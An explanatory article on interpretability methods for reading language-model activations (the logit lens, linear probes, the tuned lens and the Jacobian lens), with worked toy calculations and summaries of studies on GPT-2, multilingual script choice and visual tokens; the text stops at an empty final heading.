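# Logit Lens and Linear Probes: Reading Information from a Language Model's Intermediate Activations

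## Activations, the residual stream and the output layer

The logit lens and the linear probe are two methods for reading what a language model has computed partway through processing a text. A language model runs in layers, and each layer produces a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every word or part of a word in the text. These vectors are the model's activations. Each can contain thousands of numbers, which a person can't interpret just by looking at them. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the model's own output layer to translate an activation into words. A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on examples to assign a label to an activation, such as "plural noun" or "false statement". Both methods belong to interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

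### From a prompt to a final vector

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example prompt "So long and thanks for", after which an illustrative model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a word from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

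Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. English tokens mostly match whole words, often with a space attached. Words in other languages are more often split into several tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein. Any method that translates activations into the model's vocabulary can output only these tokens, some of which are just parts of words.

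Most large language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. In the simplest designs, it then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. At one token per word, the prompt above becomes five vectors of equal length. The vectors had length 512 in the original transformer. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, has vectors of length 16,384, 126 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to the draft textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025).

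Each layer then does two things. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at *for* receives a weighted mixture of material from *So*, *long*, *and* and *thanks*. A feedforward network (also called an MLP) then transforms each position's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Each takes a normalized copy, computes an update and adds the update to the running total. If h₀ is the starting vector at one position, and a and f are the updates from attention and the feedforward network, then

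h₁ = h₀ + a₁ + f₁

h₂ = h₁ + a₂ + f₂ = h₀ + a₁ + f₁ + a₂ + f₂

and so on to the last layer. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is the activation there.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the stream metaphor and describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but later layers can read what earlier layers wrote to it, because information stays there until a layer writes its negative. The paper points out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the layers below have about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many pieces of information must therefore share the same dimensions, which is a good part of why activations are hard to read.

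The content of the stream changes with depth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the stream at the first layer as encoding little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, the output layer can compute the next token directly from the stream. The vector at the position of *for* therefore mainly represents *for* at the first layer and the next token, *all*, at the last.

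### The output layer, worked by hand

The model turns the last activation into probabilities by normalizing it, multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix, and applying softmax. A model with three-number activations and a three-word vocabulary is enough to show all three steps.

Suppose the final activation at *for* is (3, 1, 2). Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the numbers, here 2, and divides by their standard deviation, here 0.816. The result is (1.22, −1.22, 0). Real models then multiply each number by a learned gain and add a learned offset, which this example leaves at 1 and 0. (Many recent models skip the subtraction of the mean.)

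The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit, or raw score, is the dot product of its vector with the normalized activation, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The token *all* has the vector (2, 0, 1), so its logit is 2 × 1.22 + 0 × (−1.22) + 1 × 0, or 2.45 using the unrounded activation. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, here 15.28, so that the final values are positive and sum to one.

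| Token | Its vector in the unembedding matrix | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | (2, 0, 1) | 2.45 | 11.58 | 0.758 |
| the | (1, 0, 2) | 1.22 | 3.40 | 0.223 |
| your | (0, 1, 2) | −1.22 | 0.29 | 0.019 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit would not change the probabilities, and the gap of 1.22 between *all* and *the* makes *all* 3.4 times as probable as *the*, whatever the other tokens' logits are. Normalization also discards information. The activations (30, 10, 20) and (13, 11, 12) normalize to the same vector as (3, 1, 2), so the model would make the same prediction from all three.

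Jurafsky and Martin note that the unembedding matrix is usually the transpose of the embedding matrix. Elhage and colleagues warn against concluding from this that unembedding undoes embedding. A transformer with no layers would pass a token's embedding straight to the unembedding, and the best it could do is learn which token tends to follow which, so it would predict "Obama" after "Barack" rather than repeat "Barack".

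### Directions and dot products

A direction is a vector whose length doesn't matter, so it is usually scaled to length one. The dot product of an activation with a direction of length one is how far the activation extends along that direction, so it measures how much of the direction the activation contains. Adding one unit of the direction to the activation raises the dot product by exactly one, and adding any vector at right angles to the direction doesn't change it.

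In the example, scaling the vector for *all* to length one gives (0.89, 0, 0.45), and its dot product with the normalized activation is 1.10. Subtracting 1.10 times this unit vector from the normalized activation leaves (0.24, −1.22, −0.49), whose dot product with *all* is zero. Interpretability researchers call removing a direction in this way *ablation*.

As a side effect, the subtraction lowers the logit of *the* from 1.22 to −0.73, because the vectors for *all* and *the* point in similar directions. A dot product measures overlap, so when two directions overlap with each other, their dot products with an activation do not measure separate components of it.

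Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (the same direction). The normalized activation has a cosine similarity of 0.63 with *all* and 0.32 with *the*. The output layer uses dot products, so a token can get a high logit because its vector is long. If the vector for *the* were twice as long, its logit would double to 2.45 and tie with *all*, but its cosine similarity would stay at 0.32.

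Directions are a better unit of analysis than the individual numbers in an activation, at least in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so nothing in the architecture makes the 400th number of the stream special. Inside a feedforward network, however, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which gives the individual axes a meaning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

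### Measures

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution as the average of −log *p* over its outcomes. With natural logarithms, the distribution in the table has an entropy of 0.62, against 1.10 for an even three-way split. Cross-entropy is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability a prediction gave to the outcome that occurred, and outcomes follow the true distribution. Developers train language models to lower cross-entropy. In training, the truth is a single known token, so the model above would have a loss of 0.28 if the next word were *all* and 3.95 if it were *your*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to a prediction is their cross-entropy minus the entropy of the true distribution. It is zero only when the two are identical. If the table gives the true distribution, the KL divergence from it to an even three-way split is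 0.48.

Other metrics score a classifier or a regression. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so a classifier that always answers "no" gets 50%, even on data where "no" is right nine times in ten. R² scores predictions of quantities, such as a date or a latitude. It is one minus the ratio of the predictor's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and negative values are worse.

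### The linear representation hypothesis

Directions in activation space are useful for reading a model only if concepts line up with them. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as "female" or "French" has a direction, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. If so, adding the direction to an activation, a technique called steering, should push the model's behaviour towards the concept.

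Calvin University's teaching notebook *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* takes a language model's embedding for *small*, adds the difference between the embeddings for *biggest* and *big*, and looks for the token whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. That token is *smallest*, so the difference between *biggest* and *big* acts as a direction for "superlative" that also works on *small*.

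Researchers use the linear representation hypothesis to make claims of different scope. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which models represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak version should be called a hypothesis, because a failure for one concept in one model does not count against it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, which differ over which representations count as the same.

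Part of the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction at the last layer. The output layer scores every token by a dot product, so a preference for a token is a direction there. Lee and colleagues caution that two well-known theoretical arguments for linear representation apply only to this layer. Experiments have to test whether the hypothesis holds for each concept in the intermediate layers, which are the ones people want to read.

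### Present, easily read, used

A readout is any map, fixed or trained, from an activation to something a person can interpret. The logit lens is a readout that shows which words an activation favours, meaning those it gives high logits. A linear probe is the usual readout for finding which labelled property can be predicted from an activation. An activation can clearly favour certain words but be useless for predicting a given property, or the reverse.

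The logit lens and linear probes do not by themselves show what the model is doing. Much confusion about these methods comes from treating three claims as one: that an activation contains some information, that the information is easy to read, and that the model uses it.

Presence is the weakest standard. Information about a property is present in an activation if knowing the activation exactly would reduce uncertainty about the property, however elaborate the calculation required. By this standard, the raw text of a long multiplication problem already contains the answer. A model's layers can change the form of information about a prompt or discard some of it, but they cannot add any beyond what is in the prompt and the model's weights.

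How easily a property can be read from an activation depends on the form in which it is stored and on the kind of readout. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes scored only 62–75% when classifying discs as black or white, but 99% at the fourth layer when classifying them as the current player's or the opponent's. Colour follows from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and turns normally alternate. The low score therefore came from a mismatch between the labels and the model's format, and a researcher who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the information was missing. For this reason, it is better to call a property *decodable*, meaning that a stated kind of readout can predict it from the activation better than a stated baseline. Barez and colleagues describe this as a shift from "can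 we extract it?" to "how easily can we extract it?", and they note that a low probe score does not show that a property is absent.

A linear probe can read information from an activation even if later parts of the model don't use it. Suppose the toy model's final activation is (3, 1, 2) when the prompt comes from a novel and (13, 11, 12) when it comes from a web forum. A linear probe that averages the three numbers gets 2 or 12, so it always identifies the source correctly. But the output layer first subtracts that average, so the next-word probabilities are identical in both cases. Barez and colleagues describe something similar in real models, where later layers never use some "leftover" information from earlier processing.

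Settling this requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes, which a readout alone does not do. Shifting (13, 11, 12) down to (3, 1, 2) erases the probe's signal but leaves every probability unchanged. Removing the *all* direction from the normalized activation lowers the probability of *all*, but only from 0.76 to 0.63, and *all* remains the most likely word, because the removal also lowers the other two logits.

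## The logit lens

The logit lens applies a model's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer. To see what a 48-layer model has computed by layer 20, a researcher takes the activation there, skips the other 28 layers and feeds it directly to the output layer. This gives a next-token distribution for layer 20, which the model doesn't normally produce.

### Procedure

Reading a single activation takes five steps:

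1. Run the model on a prompt and record the activation at the chosen layer and token position.
2. Apply the model's final normalization to it.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix.
4. Apply softmax.
5. Rank the tokens and look at the first few.

In symbols, with h_ℓ for the activation at layer ℓ and W_U for the unembedding matrix, the distribution is

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

At the last layer, this formula gives the model's actual output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks this on every prompt. The lens needs no training because it uses only the trained model's own normalization and unembedding matrix.

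*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the method in a second way. The final activation equals h_ℓ plus the updates of all later layers, and the logit lens sets those updates to zero. In the toy model, the final activation at *for* was (3, 1, 2). Suppose the activation at some middle layer is (2, 1, 3) and the remaining layers add (1, 0, −1). The middle activation normalizes to (0, −1.22, 1.22), which gives *the* a logit of 2.45, and *all* and *your* 1.22 each. The lens therefore assigns *the* a probability of 0.63, although the model ultimately predicts *all*.

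Researchers usually apply the lens to every layer and position and display the results as a grid. Each cell contains the top token, and the cell's colour shows a value such as the token's probability or rank.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The 2020 blog post that named the method, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT*, applied it to the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. That model has 48 layers, activations of length 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. (A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an older language model, had introduced nearly the same technique a few months earlier.)

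The test text was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top tokens were often nonsense in the earliest layers, then shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better guesses, though some positions skipped a phase. After "an aut", the lens showed *oreceptor* and then settled on the correct *oregressive*. After "model with 175", it showed *million* and later a comma, but the true next word was *billion*. The readings converge on the model's own prediction, whether or not it is right. The model's final top token usually ranked near the top by the middle layers.

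The comparison with the input surprised nostalgebraist more. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so applying the lens to the starting vector at a position gives roughly the token at that position. After a single layer, the distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input, as measured by KL divergence. One might instead expect the early layers to resemble the input, the middle ones a mixture, and the late ones the output.

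An addendum to the post qualified this result. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a true distance, and the jump after the first layer was much smaller when nostalgebraist measured it from the input. The input token also often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,257. In one prompt the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice, so a good model should copy *plasma* the second time. GPT-2 did, but at the position where it made that prediction, *plasma* reached the top only in the very last layers. At the word's first occurrence, later layers preserved it strikingly well by rank, which the top tokens alone would not show.

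### Why it works at all

The logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states explicitly. Nothing in the definition of a neural network guarantees this. A model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its activations by an arbitrary amount at each layer. The activations would still contain all the information, but the logit lens would return gibberish.

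Transformers mostly don't do this, and *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons. First, the residual connection means that layers only add to the stream, so a layer that does little leaves the coordinates as they were. To rotate the stream, a layer would have to learn an update that cancels the old vector and writes the new one. Second, weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one big change. Together, these make it likely that neighbouring layers use similar coordinates and that a prediction builds up gradually. They don't explain the sudden change after GPT-2's first layer, as nostalgebraist acknowledged, and the tendency can be weak in a given model.

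### Early layers, GPT-Neo and BLOOM

The tendency is weakest between layers far apart. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of activations across layers, meaning which numbers in the vector vary and which vary together. The farther apart two layers were, the less their covariances matched, and the covariance often changed sharply at the last layer. Some layers also contain a few numbers far larger than the rest. In Pythia 12B, an open research model, two of them appear at layer 4. Normalization divides the vector by its overall spread, so a few huge numbers can shrink all the others.

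The updates that the lens leaves out can also cause bad readings. Setting them to zero does little harm if they average to zero over many prompts, but they may not. If the later layers of the toy model add (1, 0, −1) on every prompt, they push *all* up relative to *the*, and the lens, which omits this push, will always score *the* too high relative to *all*. Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model modelled on GPT-3. They averaged the lens's distributions over many positions, did the same for the model's final distributions, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. For most layers it was 4 to 5 bits (a bit is 0.69 in natural-log units). The same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 12B and Pythia 160M, a model about one seventy-fifth the size.

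The plain logit lens fails to extract useful information from GPT-Neo. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried keeping the model's last layer and skipping only the layers before it, on the theory that the last layer converts the residual stream into the output format. This helped somewhat, but in the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B the top tokens still made no sense before layer 21.

The logit lens fails in another way on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT 125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the lens's top token is often the input token itself, which disappeared after one layer in GPT-2. If this were a prediction, the model would be predicting that every word repeats. The lens therefore extracts different kinds of information from different models, and a researcher has to check which kind before interpreting a grid. Learned corrections such as the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens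 address much of this problem.

When the logit lens shows no sign of a word in the early layers, the model may not have worked out the word yet, or it may hold it in a format the lens can't read. The lens alone can't show which. *Semantic Gravity Wells* studies why instructions that forbid a word backfire. In the 28-layer model it examines, the forbidden word's probability stays near zero through layer 21 and then rises steeply. In the last layers, the prompts on which the model breaks the instruction separate from those on which it follows it, but only when the instruction is included. Barez and colleagues describe a similar late convergence when a model has to continue a complex repeated pattern.

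### Directions the unembedding barely reads

Even with shared coordinates, the unembedding matrix amplifies some directions of activation space more than others. Singular value decomposition sorts the directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. For a GPT-2 model with 768-dimensional activations, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that the amplification drops almost to zero at around the 755th direction. Certain neurons write almost exclusively into the few directions after that. Their output increases the activation's norm without favouring any token. The final normalization then divides by a larger number, which flattens the probabilities but leaves the ranking unchanged, so a list of top tokens would look the same with or without these neurons.

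*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) calls the least amplified directions "dark" and asks whether they carry anything but noise. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) report in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* that they do. The team gave models a string of 64 random tokens followed by the same string again, which models normally copy almost perfectly. They then swapped the dark part of the activations, the bottom 5% of directions, between different strings over four consecutive layers. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced copying accuracy by up to 95%, whereas swapping better-amplified directions, matched for general damage to the model, left copying largely intact. When a passage contradicted what Qwen3-8B had learned in training, disrupting the dark part reduced how often the model preferred the passage's answer from 88% to 22% of cases, while its recall of facts without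 a passage hardly changed. The same interventions had milder effects on Llama-3.1-8B. The logit lens can therefore overlook directions that a model relies on heavily to use its context.

The term "dark" can mislead, however, because at the final layer these directions can determine which of the leading tokens ranks first, even though they barely affect the vocabulary as a whole. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, altered the final activation along the same bottom 5% of directions in ten models. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of equal length did, but changed the predicted distribution several times as much on average. Most of the logits that a random change moves belong to tokens with no chance of being chosen. After a sentence about pouring milk, the leading candidates may be *cup*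 and *glass*, and much of the difference between two such candidates is in the weakly amplified directions.

### Concepts without a token, and the pull of the next word

The logit lens has no entry for "black hole", because the unembedding matrix has one row per token and "black hole" is more than one token. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To reach the answer, "event horizon", the model first has to work out "black hole". Even the Jacobian lens, a corrected relative of the logit lens, showed only *black*, ranked eighth at layer 24, which could equally be part of "black coffee". Adding the vectors for *black* and *hole* doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" would have the same sum.

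A common workaround is to track the first token of a longer word or phrase, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* does. This token is a useful clue when the context is known. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models that Gong and colleagues tested completed the concept in 89.9% of cases. But the completion then comes partly from the prompt, so the lens didn't read it from the activation.

The logit lens can also miss single-token concepts, because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position and the output layer extracts that prediction. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. The model continues the first with food and the second with a shivering animal. But at the final word, the intermediate layers gave much the same top tokens for both prompts, including *not*, *no*, *made*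 and *more*, which could follow almost any prompt of this form.

Tuomi's remedy is to subtract one activation from the other before multiplying by the unembedding matrix, which cancels what the two prompts share. From layer 8 on, subtracting in one direction gave *fried*, *crispy* and *delicious*, while subtracting in the other gave animal words such as *grooming*. The method also works on information that a position holds for later use. At *Japan* in "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", the plain lens correctly shows *is* for both, since that is the next word. Subtracting the activations gives words for places in one direction and words for money in the other. However, the researcher has to choose the pair of prompts, and the result describes only how those two differ.

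### Script choice in multilingual models

Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens in *The Latin Substrate* to study how models move between writing systems. In one example, Llama-2-13B rewrites the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Neither the input nor the output uses Latin letters, but between layers 20 and 40 the lens shows *ka*, *adu* and *va*, the pieces of the romanized word *kaduva*, before the Devanagari characters appear.

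To measure this, the team counted how often a romanized piece was the top token with a probability above 0.1, as a share of all generated tokens. The test covered about 130 Malayalam words, five target scripts and five models. Romanized pieces appeared for all five scripts in every model, and more often than in earlier work on translation, repetition and fill-in-the-blank tasks. The team hypothesizes that Latin script serves as a common intermediate form in these models.

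The measurement shares some of the lens's weaknesses. The team looked only at the last ten layers, where they had seen coherent readings, so the counts can't show when romanization begins. Llama 3's tokenizer also splits Devanagari characters into pieces smaller than a character, which are unreadable in a grid, while Latin pieces stay legible, so the team used the older Llama 2 for their illustration. They describe the lens result as a sign of what is decodable, not direct causal evidence, and base their causal claims on separate experiments that alter activations.

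### Visual tokens

Many models that accept images combine a language model with an image encoder. The encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, a small connecting network maps those vectors into the language model's embedding space, and the language model processes them as if they were tokens. These visual tokens have no vocabulary entries, so they are a hard test for the logit lens.

*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of describing activations in words. All three compare an activation with a set of reference vectors and return the labels of the closest ones. EmbeddingLens takes its reference vectors from the input embedding matrix, and the logit lens takes them from the unembedding matrix. LatentLens, the team's own method, runs about three million image captions through the language model and stores the activations of their words at several layers.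 Its reference vectors therefore represent words in context, such as *clocks* in a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks.

A second AI model, GPT-5, judged whether any of the top five words fitted a marked patch of the image. Its judgments agreed substantially with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives averages over 15 models and all the layers studied.

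| Method | Reference vectors | Comparison | Visual tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | Input embeddings | Cosine similarity | 32% |
| Logit lens | Unembedding matrix | Dot product | 24% |
| LatentLens | Caption words in context | Cosine similarity | 68% |

The logit lens did worst in the lower layers, where it made fewer than a quarter of visual tokens interpretable in each of the nine models that the team assembled. In the late layers of the models built on OLMo, an open language model, the share rose to 60–80%. A tuned lens did not improve on it. The logit lens did poorly partly because, again, it tends to return what comes next in the text. On an image of printed text, LatentLens returned *couch* for the patch with that word, while the logit lens returned *es* or *potato*, which can follow "couch" but don't describe the patch.

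Some of LatentLens's lead may come from its captions, since a word from an image caption is more likely than a random vocabulary token to fit some part of a photograph. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of captions may influence the judgments. In November 2026 they also reported that, in three ready-made models, a few caption activations were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each dimension removed these "hubs" and brought the share of interpretable tokens to roughly 50–80% across all layers. Even so, the logit lens's low scores were not evidence that visual tokens lack describable content.

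### Clear and unreadable results

A clear reading shows only that the activation at this layer and position favours this token when we apply the output layer to it directly. Later layers may still overwrite the token, as *PatchLens* (2026) warns and as happened to *the* in the toy example.

It also matters how clear the reading is, because some token always comes first. Tuomi gives a threshold for chance. If an activation of length *d* pointed in a random direction, the best match among *V* tokens would have a squared cosine similarity of about

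2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

For Phi-2 the threshold is 0.89%. In the hot-dog comparison, *fried* topped the list at the word *dog* in layer 5 with only 0.6%, below the threshold. Its long vector in the unembedding matrix had inflated its logit. At the word *was*, *delicious* reached 1.9% by layer 24, about twice the threshold. Even above the threshold, the particular word deserves little weight. Tuomi compared five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All five drew the same distinction, but their lists of top ten tokens for it had an average overlap of just 0.08.

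An unreadable result supports even weaker conclusions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the subtraction method ranked no clear food word higher than 60th at the *dog* of "hot dog", yet a linear probe classified the same activation as food with near-certainty. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports a similar gap across layers. Classifiers trained on activations identified a target attribute best at intermediate layers, but classifiers given the logits of those layers almost always did markedly worse than those given the logits of the final layer.

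## The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens misses a concept if a middle layer stores it along a different direction than the last layer does. Two later methods correct the activation before passing it to the output layer. The tuned lens (2023) learns the correction that best predicts the model's final output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens (July 2026), calculates its correction from how small changes to the activation affect the last layer.

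The toy model's remaining layers turned the middle activation (2, 1, 3) into the final activation (3, 1, 2). A lens has to correct for this change, but one example doesn't show how the layers made it. They might add (1, 0, −1) to every activation. Or they might swap the first and third numbers, in which case the middle and final activations hold the same information in different coordinates. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens handle these two rules differently.

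### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens to follow how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer. They added a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ to the logit lens:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The matrix A can rotate, stretch or mix the coordinates of layer ℓ. The vector b, called the bias term, represents the average of the updates that the logit lens sets to zero. Together they form an affine map, and each layer has its own. If the toy model's later layers always add (1, 0, −1), the tuned lens can learn b = (1, 0, −1) and keep A as the identity matrix. If they swap two coordinates instead, it can learn the swap as A and keep b at zero. In both cases the tuned lens gives *all* a probability of 0.76, as the full model does, whereas the logit lens ranked *the* first with a probability of 0.63.

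Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution, while the language model stays fixed. The target is the model's own prediction, even when it is wrong. Belrose and colleagues chose this target because a readout trained on the true next word could learn things that the model hasn't. Training starts with A_ℓ as the identity matrix and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

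One could instead train a new unembedding matrix for each layer. For the largest GPT-2, each matrix would have about 80 million parameters, compared with 2.6 million for A_ℓ. The team found that new unembedding matrices took much longer to train and often gave worse predictions.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every comparison (perplexity is *e* to the power of the cross-entropy, so lower is better). On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was also much less biased than the logit lens and produced sensible predictions in the early layers.

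Other results support the idea that layers differ in their coordinates and that the differences build up gradually. In Pythia 12B, a tuned lens trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss. The loss was larger when the two layers' covariances were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). A tuned lens also still works after the model is trained further. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On chat data, it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna. On general text, its KL divergence to Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher.

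A lens could predict the output well using features that the model ignores. To check for this, the team found the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens and removed them from the model's activations. Those directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too.

These tests all measure how well the lens predicts the model's final output. That can be the wrong goal for someone who wants to know what the model has computed by layer 20. A lens that has learned which outputs usually follow certain kinds of activations can produce an answer before the model has computed it.

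### Deriving the Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it is about to. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes consciously accessible when many separate processes can read it. The team looks for functional parallels in language models, such as the ability to report a concept or reason with it, and takes no position on subjective experience.

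The derivation starts with a small change. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activation at that position and, through attention, at later positions. For a small enough δ, the shift at position *t′* is approximately

Δh_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The derivative in brackets is a Jacobian matrix. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*th number of the final activation changes with the *j*th number of the earlier activation.

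A Jacobian of this kind describes one pair of positions in one prompt. It mixes the model's general tendency to voice a concept with whatever the current prompt does with that concept. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions *t*, over the same and later positions *t′*, and over prompts:

J_ℓ = E_{t, t′ ≥ t, prompt} [∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The result is one square matrix per layer. The team used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. They computed the derivatives by backpropagation, which is also used in training, with one backward pass for each number in the final activation. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model they studied most, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

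To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and applies the usual output steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix *I*, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Using the logit lens therefore means assuming that a change in an activation reaches the last layer unchanged. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the lens vector for one token. Moving an activation at layer ℓ in the direction of this vector makes the model, on average, more likely to produce that token now or later.

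In the toy model, if the later layers swap the first and third numbers, the Jacobian is the matrix that performs the swap, and the J-lens correctly gives *all*. If they instead add (1, 0, −1) to every activation, the Jacobian is the identity matrix, because adding a constant doesn't affect how the output responds to a change in the input. The J-lens then gives the same result as the logit lens and puts *the* first. It has no bias term, so it leaves out anything the later layers add regardless of the activation.

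Including later positions in the average matters in practice. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains why with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At *Jordan*, a model already retrieves facts such as *basketball* and *Chicago*, although neither is likely to be the next word. These facts become useful a few tokens later, so an average that includes later positions can pick them up. Nanda notes that when Anthropic restricted the average to the current position, the J-lens only slightly outperformed the logit lens on its tests.

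A few pairs of positions contribute most of the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a change at each position affects the final activation at that position and each later one. Most of the strong links connected a position to itself or its close neighbours, or involved a few positions that influence many others or collect information from them. Averaging only over the 10–20% of positions with the strongest links improved the lens, which suggests that the remaining positions mainly add noise.

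### Correlation and causal effect

Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens's training objective correlational and their own method causal. To see the difference, suppose one number in an activation is 1 if the model has computed *Mars* and 0 if it hasn't, and a later layer adds *red* whenever this number is above 0.5. Across many prompts, *Mars* in the middle goes with *red* at the end, so a map fitted to predict the end from the middle learns to turn *Mars* into *red*. The derivative of *red* with respect to the number is zero at both 0 and 1, because a tiny change doesn't cross the threshold. The J-lens therefore shows *Mars*, which the residual stream carries forward, rather than *red*.

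However, the correlation in this example is causal, since changing the number from 0 to 1 would produce *red*. The J-lens is causal in a narrower sense. It averages the effects of very small changes, so it leaves out steps that later layers take only when a concept is fully present. Nanda gives much the same reason for preferring Jacobians to regression: a tiny change doesn't trigger the further processing that the concept normally would, so the lens shows what the activation contains now.

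There is even a case in which fitting and averaging give the same matrix. Let *y* be the average final activation at the current and later positions, and suppose that *y* depends only on the activation *h*. The best linear prediction of *y* from *h*, in the sense of least squared error, has the slope

W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Yan and colleagues use Stein's lemma to show that if *h* has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian equals W* exactly. In the Mars example, the number takes only the values 0 and 1, so its distribution is far from a bell curve. If it followed a bell curve centered on 0.5, many values would lie close to the threshold, and the average derivative would match the fitted slope.

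Real activations are not Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the gap between the average Jacobian and the least-squares linear fit was largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. The tuned lens also differs from the least-squares fit, because it minimizes KL divergence and predicts only the output at the current position. Calling a lens "causal" doesn't show that its readings are more useful, so we need experiments to compare the two lenses.

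### Recovering unspoken intermediates

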